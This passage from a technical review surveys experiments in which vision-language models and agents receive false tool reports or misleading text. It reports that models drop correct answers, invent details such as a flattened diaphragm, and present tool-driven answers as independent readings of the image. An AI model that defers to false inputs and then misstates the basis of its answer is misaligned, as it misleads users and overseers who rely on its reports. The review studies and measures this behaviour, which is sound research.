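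To find out what happened after wrong results, Liu and colleagues had a vision-language model check a sample of 1,000 tool calls against the images. It classed 802 of the results as checkable. In 309 of those, the tool was wrong but the agent had been right before the call. The agent switched to a wrong answer in 43 of these 309 cases (13.9%). The researchers suggest that the agent sometimes gives a tool's result more weight than its own reading of the image.

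That percentage is very uncertain. When they ran the checking model twice, its judgements of whether a result was checkable or correct differed on 35% of the calls. They also don't report how often the agent abandoned a right answer after a correct result, so the percentage can't be compared with that rate. If the agent was right before about 70% of all its calls, which is close to its final accuracy, then the 9.9% of calls that did harm are 14% of those that began with a right answer. On that assumption, wrong results did no more damage than results in general, and some of the 43 switches may have had nothing to do with the tool's error.

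The figure is still far below the 47% of right answers that MiniGPT-v2 lost. The newer model might resist errors better, but the errors also differ. MiniGPT-v2's list was wrong about the object in the question, while a wrong tool result in the newer model's logs might concern something the answer didn't depend on. The effect on that same newer model was much larger when Liu and colleagues inserted invented reports that contradicted the image on the point in question.

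In one of their examples, the agent had to count the armchairs in a room. It cropped the image, saw one armchair and then ran the small-object detector to check the rest. The detector returned two armchairs, and the agent wrote that it had "confirmed" two and gave that as its answer. When it ran without the detector call, it answered one. The second armchair was presumably a false positive, and the agent treated the detector's report as confirmation of something it hadn't seen.

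In *OpenVLHarness*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied failures rather than individual tool calls. Their software gives a model nine tools and keeps the results available for later steps. They collected 9,893 questions that Qwen3-VL-8B got wrong while using the software, and had another model, Kimi K3, label the main cause of each failure. Kimi K3's labels matched human labels for 92 of 100 sampled failures.

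On tasks that require finding or counting objects, 75% of the failures came mainly from incorrect tool output. In any group of tasks, the model ignored correct output, or received it in a form it couldn't use, in only 3% to 8% of failures. These figures aren't strong evidence that models believe detectors too readily, because most of the tools' errors seem to have been missed objects. Zhou and colleagues found that the tools tended to overlook objects or merge neighbouring ones in images with more than 25 of them. A model that can't count that many objects itself has no better number to use. Zhou and colleagues also analysed only failed runs, which leaves out every case in which Qwen3-VL-8B noticed a tool's error and answered correctly.

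Trusting the tools was a good policy on these tasks. Qwen3-VL-8B's score on CountQA, a set of counting questions, rose from 32.0 to 48.6 with the tools. On other tasks, the benefit depended on how the model received the results. In one comparison, raw access to the tools lowered its average on general and hallucination questions from 58.0 to 52.4. The average rose to 59.8 when the software added fuller tool descriptions, turned the results into labelled images with short summaries and let the model return to earlier images. A labelled image lets the model look at what is inside a box, which a line such as "person, 0.82" does not. But the comparison changes several things at once and doesn't isolate false detections. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model Zhou and colleagues tested, did better with the tools on all 22 of their benchmarks.

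### Skipping calls that are unlikely to help

Liu and colleagues responded to their logs with a gate, a small program that decides whether each call should go ahead. Ideally, it would estimate how much the call improves the chance of a right final answer:

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{call}) - P(\text{right} \mid \text{skip}).$$

A log records only what happened after the call, not what would have happened without it, so they trained the gate on a substitute measure. A call counted as useful only if it corrected a wrong answer and the agent's final answer was also right.

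The gate uses a language model to convert the text of the question, the agent's reasoning so far, any earlier tool results and the proposed call into 384 numbers. Nine more numbers record details such as which tool the agent is calling and whether it has used that tool before. The gate doesn't use the image or the result of the proposed call. A logistic regression, a simple classifier, combines all the numbers into a probability that the call is useful. If the probability is below 0.5, the tool doesn't run, and the agent gets a fixed message that the call was skipped.

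Liu and colleagues trained some gates on logs from the five benchmarks in their test and others on logs from different question sets.

| Model | Gate's training logs | Accuracy (%) | Calls per question | Token cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | No gate | 70.8 | 2.73 | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | Different question sets | 71.2 | 1.00 | 64% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | Same benchmarks | 72.5 | 1.02 | 67% |
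| Qwen3-VL-235B | No gate | 75.2 | 1.34 | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | Different question sets | 75.3 | 0.20 | 69% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | Same benchmarks | 73.9 | – | 63% |

The saving in calls is large, and accuracy changes little. The best result, a gain of 1.7 points, is somewhat suspect. For four of the five benchmarks, the number of training logs equals or nearly equals the number of test questions, so this gate probably learned from the questions it was tested on. The same approach lowered the larger model's accuracy.

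The gate also isn't very good at recognising useful calls. Given one useful call and one other, it scores the useful one higher only about two times in three. Much of its benefit seems to come from blocking tools that rarely help, since a version given only the name of the requested tool reached 72.1%. With a stricter threshold of 0.7, the 30B agent made just 0.31 calls per question and still scored 71.5%, so it apparently lost little on these benchmarks by going without most of its tool calls.

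Asking the agent to limit its own tool use worked less well. Telling it to use tools sparingly reduced calls only to 2.40 per question, and accuracy fell to 69.8%. When Liu and colleagues asked the agent to judge whether each call was worthwhile, it made 5.88 calls per question and accuracy fell to 60.0%.

The gate can't separate false detections from true ones because it acts before the detector has run. It can reduce the number of reports the model receives, but it discards some true reports along with the false. It also wouldn't help with the security camera in the driveway, where the detector runs first and its report of a person is the reason for consulting the vision-language model.

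## Experiments that insert a false tool report

Researchers can also write the false report themselves, which lets them choose both the error and the image. For the driveway case, they would have people confirm that a set of photos contains no person, tell the model that a detector found one in each photo, and let it describe the photos freely. They would count how often it flags the error, corrects it silently, adopts it or elaborates on it. No published study appears to have done this. The closest studies tell the model that a visible object is missing or give it the reverse of a finding in a medical image, and most score only the model's answer.

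### A visible object reported as missing

Liu and colleagues ran a controlled test on Qwen3-VL-30B, the model whose tool calls they had logged. They took photos from Visual Genome, a collection in which people have labelled the objects, and chose objects that were present. In place of a detector's output, they inserted one of two messages. The true message said that the detector had found the object with high confidence, and the false one said that it had found no such object. They then asked whether the object was visible and recorded the probability that the model's first word would be "yes":

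$$P_{\text{vis}} = p_\theta(y_1 = \text{yes} \mid x),$$

where $x$ contains the photo, the question and the message. They repeated the test with a prompt that told the model to distrust tool outputs that contradict what it sees. The table gives the average probabilities.

| Prompt | True report | False report |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.993 | 0.142 |
| Distrust conflicting tools | 0.991 | 0.461 |

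The two columns differed only in the message, which lowered the model's probability from near certainty to about one in seven. The warning reversed less than half of that drop.

Bayes' rule shows roughly how excessive this is. Suppose the model would have been 99% sure of the object without the detector's report. The garden-camera detector in the earlier example misses 10% of dogs and correctly reports nothing on 95% of dogless frames, so a report of no dog has a likelihood ratio of 0.10/0.95, or about 0.105. This lowers the odds from 99 to 1 to about 10 to 1, or a 91% chance. A fall to 14% would be justified if the detector missed only about one object in 600.

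The 99% is an assumption, because Liu and colleagues don't report a run without any message. Some of the 0.993 may come from the model relying on the true report. A model that ignored the photo and copied the message would score close to 1 in the first column and close to 0 in the second, and Qwen3-VL-30B's scores weren't far from that. The average doesn't show whether the model leaned towards "no" on every photo or strongly favoured "no" on most and "yes" on a few.

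This experiment tests a false miss, and a model might respond differently to a false positive. To accept a false miss, the model only has to discount visual evidence, which is easy if the object is small or half hidden. Accepting a false report of a person requires it to assert something for which the photo gives no evidence. But a false positive also names an object for which the model can invent details, which a false miss does not. Liu and colleagues could test false positives with their existing messages by pairing "detected with high confidence" with photos that lack the object.

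The result also seems to conflict with that of Guo and colleagues, who found that models often failed to recognize that a part was missing from a photo even when the detector correctly reported it as "undetected". Their simulated detector gave its result with low confidence, while the message in the Visual Genome test had no such qualification. They also had the models reason before answering, whereas Liu and colleagues measured the probability of the first word. The models in Guo and colleagues' study were mostly larger, too. Any of these differences could matter.

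### Correct answers given up after a false finding

In *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026) tested false reports in both directions and compared each answer with one the model had already given. They drew 20 yes-or-no questions at random from VQA-RAD, a public set of clinical questions about radiology images, and put them to four of Anthropic's Claude models in August 2026.

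Each test had two phases. In the first, the model saw only the image and the question, and it submitted an answer, a confidence and a one-sentence reason. In the second, Roy and colleagues kept that answer in the conversation, introduced a finding that reversed the truth and had the model answer again. They delivered the false finding in two ways:

- In the tool condition, the model could call an image-analysis tool, which returned the finding in JSON, a structured text format.
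- In the radiologist condition, the same claim appeared in the conversation as a quotation from a radiologist.

They never told the model that a finding might be false. The tool was simulated, so they could make it wrong every time.

The main measure is the commission-error rate,

$$\text{CER} = P(\text{second answer wrong} \mid \text{first answer right, claim false}).$$

The analysis leaves out questions that the model first got wrong. On a yes-or-no question, a false claim agrees with a wrong answer, so these cases can't show whether the model would resist a claim that contradicts its answer. This left 13 to 18 cases per model.

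| Model | Right at first | Wrong after tool result | Wrong after radiologist's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 | 15 (83.3%) | 16 (88.9%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 6 (42.9%) | 12 (85.7%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15 | 3 (20.0%) | 13 (86.7%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13 | 1 (7.7%) | 10 (76.9%) |

The tool's false findings misled Haiku 4.5 almost every time and Opus 5 only once. The radiologist's claim misled all four models in most cases.

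The results overstate how often some models resisted the false finding, because a model received it only if it called the tool. Sonnet 5 made no call in 7 of its 15 cases, and Roy and colleagues counted these as correct answers. It received the finding in the other 8 and gave up its answer in 3 of them (37.5%). Counting only the cases with a tool call also raises the rate to 88.2% for Haiku 4.5 and 46.2% for Sonnet 4.6, and leaves it unchanged for Opus 5. The order of the models stays the same, but the gap between Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 shrinks to less than one case.

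These samples are too small to give reliable estimates. Roy and colleagues set a stopping rule of 251 cases before the main run but stopped at 20, and they describe the study as a pilot. One error in 13 is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 36%. They also lost six Opus 5 runs to overloaded servers and couldn't give all four models the same reasoning settings.

The models' accuracy without a tool doesn't explain why some followed the false findings more than others. Haiku 4.5, which followed them most, was also the most accurate without a tool, answering 90.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 82.4% for Sonnet 4.6, 75.0% for Sonnet 5 and 72.2% for Opus 5. With 20 questions, these differences could easily be due to chance, and Roy and colleagues note that some of VQA-RAD's labels are debatable, but the results don't support the idea that Opus 5 resisted the false findings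 because it read the images better.

A simpler explanation is that Opus 5's error rate may be low largely because the tool's reports had little effect on its answers. Roy and colleagues also ran a version in which the tool returned the correct finding. Opus 5 gave the same answer in 16 of 18 cases whether the tool was right or wrong, whereas Haiku 4.5 did so in only 4 of 20. The five answers that Opus 5 initially got wrong all stayed wrong after the false finding, so the correct finding can have corrected at most two of them.

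Guo and colleagues also tested Sonnet 4.6, giving it a true report after it had answered. Its correct answers rose from 52 to 57 out of 118, a net gain of five from 66 wrong answers. In Roy and colleagues' test, it changed 6 of 14 right answers after a false report. It therefore seems to have changed right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. But the two studies used different images and wording, and a missing aeroplane engine conflicts with what a model has learned far more strongly than an unusual X-ray does.

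### The source of the claim and how it arrives

The gap between the tool and the radiologist is unlikely to be chance for the two newest models. In nine cases, Opus 5 kept its answer after the tool result and gave it up after the radiologist's claim, and in no case did it do the opposite. If the two conditions were equally persuasive, each of these nine cases could have gone either way, like a coin toss. The probability that all nine would point in the same direction is

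$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{9} \approx 0.004,$$

or 0.012 after a correction for testing four models. For Sonnet 5, all ten such cases pointed the same way, with a corrected value of 0.008. The corrected value for Sonnet 4.6 was 0.063, short of the usual threshold of 0.05, and Haiku 4.5 deferred so often in both conditions that there was almost no gap to test.

Roy and colleagues had predicted that the source would make no difference, because Gaube and colleagues had found none when they gave doctors wrong advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. But Roy and colleagues' tool and radiologist conditions differed in more than the label. The tool result was JSON, came in a part of the conversation reserved for tool output and appeared only when the model called the tool. The radiologist's claim was ordinary prose and always appeared. The study covers two of the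 four combinations of source and delivery, shown here with the commission-error rates across the four models.

| Source | Result of a tool call | Text placed in the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | 7.7% to 83.3% | No data |
| Radiologist | No data | 76.9% to 88.9% |

A model may give more weight to a radiologist's claim than to a machine's. It may also discount tool output whatever its source, or treat prose in the conversation as the user's opinion and defer to it. Roy and colleagues can't separate these explanations, and they propose testing the two missing combinations of source and format next. When they tried two other wordings of the radiologist's claim, all four models still gave up at least 53.8% of their right answers, so the effect doesn't depend on one phrase.

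The combination missing from the top row matters most for the driveway case. A system that writes "Objects detected: person (0.82)" into the prompt gives the model a machine's claim as text it did not request. If the gap comes from how the claim was delivered, even a model like Opus 5 might follow such a list about as often as it followed the radiologist. If it comes from who or what made the claim, the model might resist the list as much as it resisted the tool. The 7.7% rate therefore can't be assumed to hold when a detection is simply written into the prompt.

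### Reporting an absent finding and denying a real one

Some of the false findings denied an abnormality that was present, like a detector's miss, and the others reported one that was absent, like a false positive. For the tool condition, Roy and colleagues give separate rates only for the denials. Subtracting those cases from the totals gives the rates for reports of absent abnormalities.

| Model | Tool denies a real finding | Tool reports an absent finding |
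|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 8 (87.5%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.0% | Between 25% and 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 6 (16.7%) | 2 of 9 (22%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 of 6 (16.7%) | 0 of 7 |

For Sonnet 4.6, a rate of 50% fits several ways of dividing its 14 cases, so the second column can only give a range.

These are probably the most direct figures available on how current models respond when a tool reports something that an image doesn't show. They suggest that false positives mislead a model about as often as false misses do, but with only six to ten cases per group, a difference of even 20 or 30 percentage points could go unnoticed. Opus 5's zero is weak evidence because a model that accepted the false report 35% of the time would still make no errors in seven cases about one time in 20. Sonnet 5's nine cases may include some in which it never called the tool.

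The images also matter, because many radiology findings are subtle and a model that is unsure of its own reading has more reason to defer. A person in a driveway would be far more obvious than a slightly enlarged heart, so a model should be able to reject a false report of a person more easily. But many of a detector's false positives come from lookalikes, and a coat on a fence at dusk may be about as ambiguous as an X-ray.

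### What the models wrote

Roy and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 read every reason that the models gave for their second answers and label whether it mentioned a disagreement with the claim and whether it cited the tool or the image. They did not ask the models whether they noticed a conflict, because the question could have prompted them to look for one.

The commission errors fell into 11 groups by model and condition. In ten of these, the model never mentioned a conflict in its reasons. In the eleventh, from the radiologist condition, it did so in 2 of 13. So none of the 25 wrong answers that followed the tool's false findings included any sign that the model had just said the opposite.

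The study gives only indirect evidence on whether models flagged conflicts when they kept their right answers. Roy and colleagues compared Sonnet 5's labels with a simple search for telltale phrases, and their agreement figures imply that Sonnet 5 found a mention of conflict in about 39 of the 293 reasons. Only two of these accompanied commission errors, so the models evidently flagged conflicts in other cases, presumably when they rejected a claim. But some of the 293 reasons followed correct findings, so the figures don't show how often a model that resisted a false report would have warned a user about it.

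In each group of commission errors, between two thirds and all of the reasons the models gave cited the image as the basis for the wrong answer. Haiku 4.5 did not mention the tool in 40% of its errors after a false tool result. A reader would take these reasons for independent readings of the image, although the same model had interpreted the same image the opposite way a moment earlier.

The diaphragm, the muscle beneath the lungs, normally forms a dome on each side, and overinflated lungs flatten it. In one case, Opus 5 first wrote that both sides kept their normal curve, with "no flattening to suggest hyperinflation". After the radiologist's false claim, it described "hyperexpanded lungs with loss of the normal diaphragmatic dome contour" and said this agreed with the radiologist.

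The false claim reversed the answer to a yes-or-no question, so Opus 5 probably added the flattened diaphragm itself. If so, it not only accepted a finding that wasn't there but elaborated on it, as with the phantom person's hooded jacket. The model had described the diaphragm correctly in its first answer, so an inability to read the image is an unlikely cause.

This is a single example, and Roy and colleagues don't count how often the models invented such details. The labels also have a weakness, because Sonnet 5, which assigned them, was one of the four models tested, and no person checked its judgements.

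### Asking the model whether the detector is right

A model that doesn't mention a conflict unprompted may still recognise one when asked. *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) tested this with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two leading models of that year. It used a real detector's output on 214 images from ALFRED, a benchmark in which a software agent carries out household tasks in simulated rooms. For each image, the model received the detections and the current task, and had to accept or reject the detections. It was supposed to reject them only if they were wrong about an object that mattered for the task, for example if the detector labelled a tomato as an apple when the task was to fetch a tomato.

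GPT-4o's F1 for identifying wrong detections ranged from 66 to 69 out of 100 across prompts, and Gemini's from 56 to 67. If half of the detections were wrong, a model that rejected every detection would score 67. Neither model was therefore very good at this task, although recent models may do better.

Sun and colleagues also tried prompts that added a warning that the tool can err, the detector's confidence scores (as in "person, 0.82"), or a checklist of possible mistakes. For both models, the prompts with confidence scores gave the lowest F1, whether or not the model reasoned first. The differences were only a few points, but they provide no evidence that the scores help a model judge the report. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because raw scores need interpretation.

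### Telling the model to verify the report

Roy and colleagues repeated the tool condition with an added instruction to check automated findings against the image. The number of commission errors fell for three of the four models:

| Model | Right at first | Wrong, no instruction | Wrong, told to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 | 15 (83.3%) | 9 (50.0%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 6 (42.9%) | 3 (21.4%) |
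| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15 | 3 (20.0%) | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13 | 1 (7.7%) | 1 (7.7%) |

None of these changes is statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but they are in the same direction as in the Visual Genome experiment, where a similar warning also helped. In both studies, the model that had followed false reports most often still did so about half the time with the warning.

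The instruction did not make the model more likely to flag a conflict. None of the remaining wrong answers mentioned one, and all of them now cited the image. In these cases, a user who asked the model to verify the tool's finding would have received a wrong answer that looked verified.

Neither experiment tests whether such a warning might make a model reject a correct report of something it has overlooked. Roy and colleagues gave the warning only with false findings. Liu and colleagues also tested theirs with true reports, and it made almost no difference, but those reports described objects the model could probably see anyway.

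Sun and colleagues found signs of this drawback in an experiment with a deliberately broken calculator. When GPT-3.5 reasoned step by step, it answered 46% of the arithmetic problems correctly with the broken calculator and 81% once the prompt warned that the tool could be wrong. But when models had to accept or reject results from an even mix of right and wrong ones, the warnings made smaller models, including GPT-3.5, reject many correct results. Larger models such as GPT-4 still accepted wrong results about as often as they rejected correct ones. A warning can therefore change how much a model trusts a tool without making the model better at recognising errors.

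### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

People also give up good judgements when a machine contradicts them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The suggestions for the first 10 mammograms were correct, but the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong. The table gives the average percentage of mammograms each group rated correctly.

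| Experience | Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Wrong suggestions that made a mammogram look more serious than it was are the nearest equivalent of a false positive. Inexperienced radiologists were the most biased towards these suggestions, averaging 4.0 on the study's measure, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced radiologists and 1.2 for very experienced ones. In the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), Dratsch said he had expected wrong suggestions to influence the less experienced radiologists but was surprised that they also affected the experts.

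The inexperienced radiologists' 19.8% and Haiku 4.5's similar result measure different things. Dratsch and colleagues compared mammograms that had correct suggestions with others that had wrong ones, and the comparison includes no ratings made without a suggestion. The fall of about 60 points therefore combines the help from correct suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. Roy and colleagues counted only answers the model had already got right.

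The radiologists also had a reason to trust the system, which had been right ten times in a row. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, cautions against applying the figures directly to medical practice, partly because the AI was simulated. The Claude models had no track record to rely on, because Roy and colleagues ran each case in a separate session. A vision-language model in a security system may also lack one, because it often processes each alert separately and can't learn that the driveway camera raises false alarms every windy night.

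Another experiment with human readers tested something closer to a false detection. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans both with and without AI findings. Some findings were false positives, in which the AI had marked a harmless variation in an artery as an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge. The inexperienced readers rated the scans with false positives as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but in only 7 of 30 with it. At least 12 of their 19 correct readings changed, although some may have moved only one step up the scale of suspicion. The moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and the very experienced ones stayed at 19.

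Expertise protected the readers completely in one experiment and partly in the other. Roy and colleagues' results are less simple. Opus 5 resisted the tool as an expert would but followed the radiologist's claim as a novice would, and it had the lowest unaided accuracy of the four models.

### Wrong tool results outside images

Models that analyse data tables also accept false tool results. In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) asked agents questions such as which shop had the highest revenue. The agent ran a calculation, and the researchers' software altered the result before the agent saw it, for example by attaching the right amount to the wrong shop. They left the table unchanged, so the agent could check the result against it, much as a vision-language model can check a detection against the photo.

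A GPT model succeeded on 92% to 99% of 118 tasks when its tools returned correct results, depending on the software framework that ran it. When the software was set to alter tool results, the model succeeded on 59% to 67%. This drop understates the effect of altered results, because the model received one in only 74% to 86% of runs. It didn't always use a tool whose output the software could alter. Most of the tables had fewer than ten rows, so the correct answer was usually easy to find by looking.

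Models also differed on 34 numerical tasks in the same framework, where altered tool results cut GPT-5.4-mini's success rate from 100% to 32% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 100% to 68%. Since models also trust plausible tool output on tasks without images, weak vision can't be the only cause.

Tao and Yin also recorded whether an agent had checked a result before adopting it. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) argues for recording this, because an agent that never notices a problem needs a different remedy from one that notices but can't work around it. When Tao and Yin's software altered only the first result, simply trying again helped a great deal, because the tool then returned the correct value. When the software could also alter later results, some agents checked and still adopted the wrong answer. A false detection is more like this second case, because a model that reruns the same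 detector on the same photo of the driveway will normally get the same false report of a person.

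## Experiments that measure which source the answer follows

Other researchers pair an image with a false sentence about it and record whether the model's answer agrees with the text or the image. The prompt usually calls the sentence context or gives no source, and doesn't attribute it to a detector, so the results don't measure how much a model relies on detectors in particular. But these experiments cover hundreds or thousands of questions per model instead of 20, which is enough to study what makes a model follow one source over the other.

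### Matching, corrupted and irrelevant text

Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, tested ten models from 2024 on 5,500 questions. The questions were about ordinary photos (1,000), scanned documents (1,000), maths problems with figures (1,000) and which brand a web page belonged to (2,500). For each question in the first three groups, GPT-4o wrote a short matching description that led to the right answer and a short corrupted one that led to a wrong answer. For a photo of a pizza with green peppers, the corrupted text mentioned "green broccoli florets" instead. The researchers used random passages from Wikipedia as irrelevant text. They told the models in the prompts that the text might contain errors.

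The broccoli sentence reaches the model the same way as a detection written into the prompt, but it directly answers the question. It also replaces something visible with something else, whereas a false "person, 0.82" adds an object to an empty part of the scene. It reads like a caption by someone who has seen the photo, and it has no score to suggest doubt.

To measure text bias, Deng and colleagues first asked each question with only the image and then with only the text. They kept the questions on which the two answers differed and gave the model both sources. If $p_{\text{txt}}$ is the share of final answers that matched the text-only answer and $p_{\text{img}}$ the share that matched the image-only answer, the text preference ratio is

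$$\text{TPR} = \frac{p_{\text{txt}}}{p_{\text{txt}} + p_{\text{img}}}.$$

The ratio leaves out answers that match neither source, so it can understate the harm. Qwen2-VL-7B had a ratio of 29% on photos with corrupted text. Its accuracy fell by 35 points, but it could have fallen by at most 29 if every answer had matched one of the two sources. The table therefore also gives accuracy, first with no added text and then with corrupted text.

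| Model | Photos (%) | Documents (%) | Maths (%) | Text preference, photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9 → 68.2 | 87.0 → 84.6 | 56.3 → 49.3 | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4 → 70.8 | 85.0 → 73.6 | 58.9 → 41.2 | 27.1% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5 → 50.8 | 90.5 → 57.5 | 55.4 → 28.9 | 29.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.8 → 51.6 | 69.4 → 38.2 | 52.3 → 23.9 | 52.4% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 76.3 → 49.3 | 74.0 → 38.4 | 44.9 → 32.9 | 59.4% |
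| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 83.0 → 42.9 | 64.0 → 15.1 | 34.0 → 21.7 | 67.6% |
| Phi3.5 | 75.7 → 35.2 | 78.2 → 50.5 | 43.1 → 22.2 | 74.1% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 81.0 → 37.6 | 57.7 → 11.0 | 36.2 → 20.6 | 74.4% |
| Claude Haiku | 50.1 → 25.5 | 68.8 → 40.2 | 41.0 → 19.8 | 82.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.5 → 28.7 | 53.6 → 10.0 | 35.8 → 19.7 | 85.5% |

Claude Sonnet was the only model whose score on photos did not fall when the text was corrupted. LLaVA-NeXT-7B did worst, scoring 28.7%. Claude Sonnet, GPT-4o and Molmo scored 16% to 19% when given the corrupted text without a photo, so LLaVA-NeXT-7B seems to have made little use of the photos once it had a false description.

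Matching text raised every model's accuracy on photos, to between 78% and 94%. LLaVA-NeXT-7B's text preference was almost the same for matching text (86.3%) as for corrupted text (85.5%), while Claude Sonnet's was 49.9% for matching text and 9.6% for corrupted text. Claude Sonnet's larger gap doesn't prove that it recognised false descriptions. With matching text, the image-only and text-only answers differ mostly when the model has misread the image, and the model may be less confident on those questions.

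The web pages more closely resemble a detection list, which may contain one false entry among several true ones. The model received a screenshot and the page's text, which began with an inserted statement that this was the official page of an invented brand. The genuine text followed and often named the real brand. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet lost no accuracy and Qwen2-VL-7B lost three points, but Molmo fell from 87.4% to 41.4%. The prompt for this task called the screenshot the primary source and warned of attacks, and an invented brand is easier to doubt than a detector's false report of a person in a driveway.

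### What makes a model follow the text

Telling the models which source to use made little difference. When Deng and colleagues changed the instruction from "focus on the text" to "focus on the image", Qwen2-VL-7B's average text preference fell from 16.8% to 14.2%. Telling LLaVA-NeXT-7B to focus on the image raised its accuracy on photos with corrupted text from 28.7% to 34.3%, still far below the 79.5% it scored without any text.

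Larger models relied on the text somewhat less. From the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-NeXT to the 34-billion-parameter version, text preference fell by 18 points on photos but only 5 on documents. Most of the improvement in distinguishing correct text from incorrect text came between 7 billion and 13 billion parameters.

Random Wikipedia passages rarely changed answers about photos. To test relevance, the researchers used a search program to find passages that shared words with the question but were unrelated to the photo. Models preferred the text more when the passage ranked higher in the search results. The effect may be small, since Molmo's text preference ratio was above 10% for the top-ranked passages and 9.4% for random ones. A detection of a person is highly relevant to a question about people, so on this evidence a model is unlikely to ignore it.

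Phi3.5 also followed all three kinds of text more often when the text came before the image. An operator can easily put the photo before the detection report, although prompt order was tested on only one model.

The fifth factor was the model's certainty, calculated from the token probabilities of its image-only and text-only answers. When a model was sure of one answer and unsure of the other, it tended to follow the source of the answer it was sure of. When it was unsure of both, it often gave an answer that matched neither.

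### Reducing text bias through training

Deng and colleagues then trained two of the models on just 1,000 examples. A fifth were text-only, a fifth were ordinary image questions, and the rest were image questions with matching, corrupted or irrelevant text. The table shows accuracy on new photo questions.

| Model | No text | Matching text | Corrupted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.5 | 92.3 | 28.7 |
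| LLaVA-NeXT-7B, trained | 77.5 | 87.6 | 71.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5 | 92.8 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, trained | 84.2 | 87.0 | 82.7 |

Training removed most of the harm from false text but lowered performance by about five points when the text was true. LLaVA-NeXT-7B still preferred matching text in 59.7% of conflicts, compared with 20.0% for corrupted text, so it had not simply learned to ignore text. GPT-4o had to use similar sentence structures for the true and false descriptions, so the model being trained probably had to check them against the photo. Without the text-only training examples, models could start to reject text indiscriminately.

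The benefit of training on false captions carried over unevenly to other tasks. Averaged over the three kinds of text, LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy rose from 46.4% to 72.3% on web pages and from 51.1% to 56.2% on documents, but only from 41.0% to 41.6% on maths. Such training might also help with false detections, but the gains are too uneven to assume that it would.

As the origin of the bias, Deng and colleagues propose an imbalance in the training data. Vision-language models are built on language models, so they have learned from many more text-only examples, $N$, than examples with images, $M$. Under certain assumptions, the researchers derive upper limits on a model's expected error for each kind of input. Both limits include a term $\varepsilon_{\text{cross}}$, the largest difference between the two errors that any setting of the model's parameters could produce, but with different weights:

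$$\text{text only: } \frac{M}{N+M}\,\varepsilon_{\text{cross}}, \qquad \text{with images: } \frac{N}{N+M}\,\varepsilon_{\text{cross}}.$$

With nine text-only examples for every example with an image, the weights are 0.9 for text-only inputs and 0.1 for inputs with images, so the limit on errors is much looser for inputs with images.

This is only suggestive, because an upper limit doesn't measure the actual error and the result doesn't address which part of a mixed input an answer will follow. The training experiment also suggests that the amount of data isn't the whole explanation, since 1,000 examples barely changed $N$ or $M$ but removed most of the bias.

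### Unusual photos with misleading context

In *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, Lai and Huang (2026) tested newer models in April and May 2026. They call it "contextual sycophancy" when outside text overrides what the image shows. Their test has 998 images, half ordinary photos and half generated pictures of odd scenes, such as ice cream in a microwave. A Gemini model wrote a question for each image, along with a true, a false and an irrelevant sentence. For the odd scenes, the false sentence described what people would normally expect, such as leftovers in the microwave. The prompt instructed the tested models to prioritize the image if it conflicted with the text.

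GPT-4o mini graded each answer twice. For correctness, it gave 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for a refusal or an uncertain answer and 0 for a wrong one. In a separate step, without seeing the right answer, it judged whether the response contained the claim in the added text. If $F_i$ is 1 when answer $i$ contains the false claim, and $E_i$ is 1 when the answer is wrong, the two rates are

$$\text{Follow} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i F_i, \qquad \text{Sycophancy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i F_i E_i,$$

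where $N$ is now the number of answers. GPT-5.1 followed the false text in 92.0% of cases and was also wrong in 89.0%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 54.0% and 37.5%, so about one answer in six contained the false claim without being graded wrong. Some of these answers may have mentioned the text's claim and then corrected it, which would be flagging, but the grades don't show this.

The table gives average correctness on the odd scenes, as a percentage, and the share of answers that followed the false text.

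| Model | No text | True text | False text | Followed false text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 26.3 | 17.8 | 7.9 | 92.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking | 35.7 | 22.0 | 41.7 | 54.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6 | 29.3 | 52.3 | 54.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.3 | 44.1 | 66.7 | 29.3% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 36.1 | 38.3 | 49.3 | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct | 56.2 | 60.1 | 77.8 | 14.2% |

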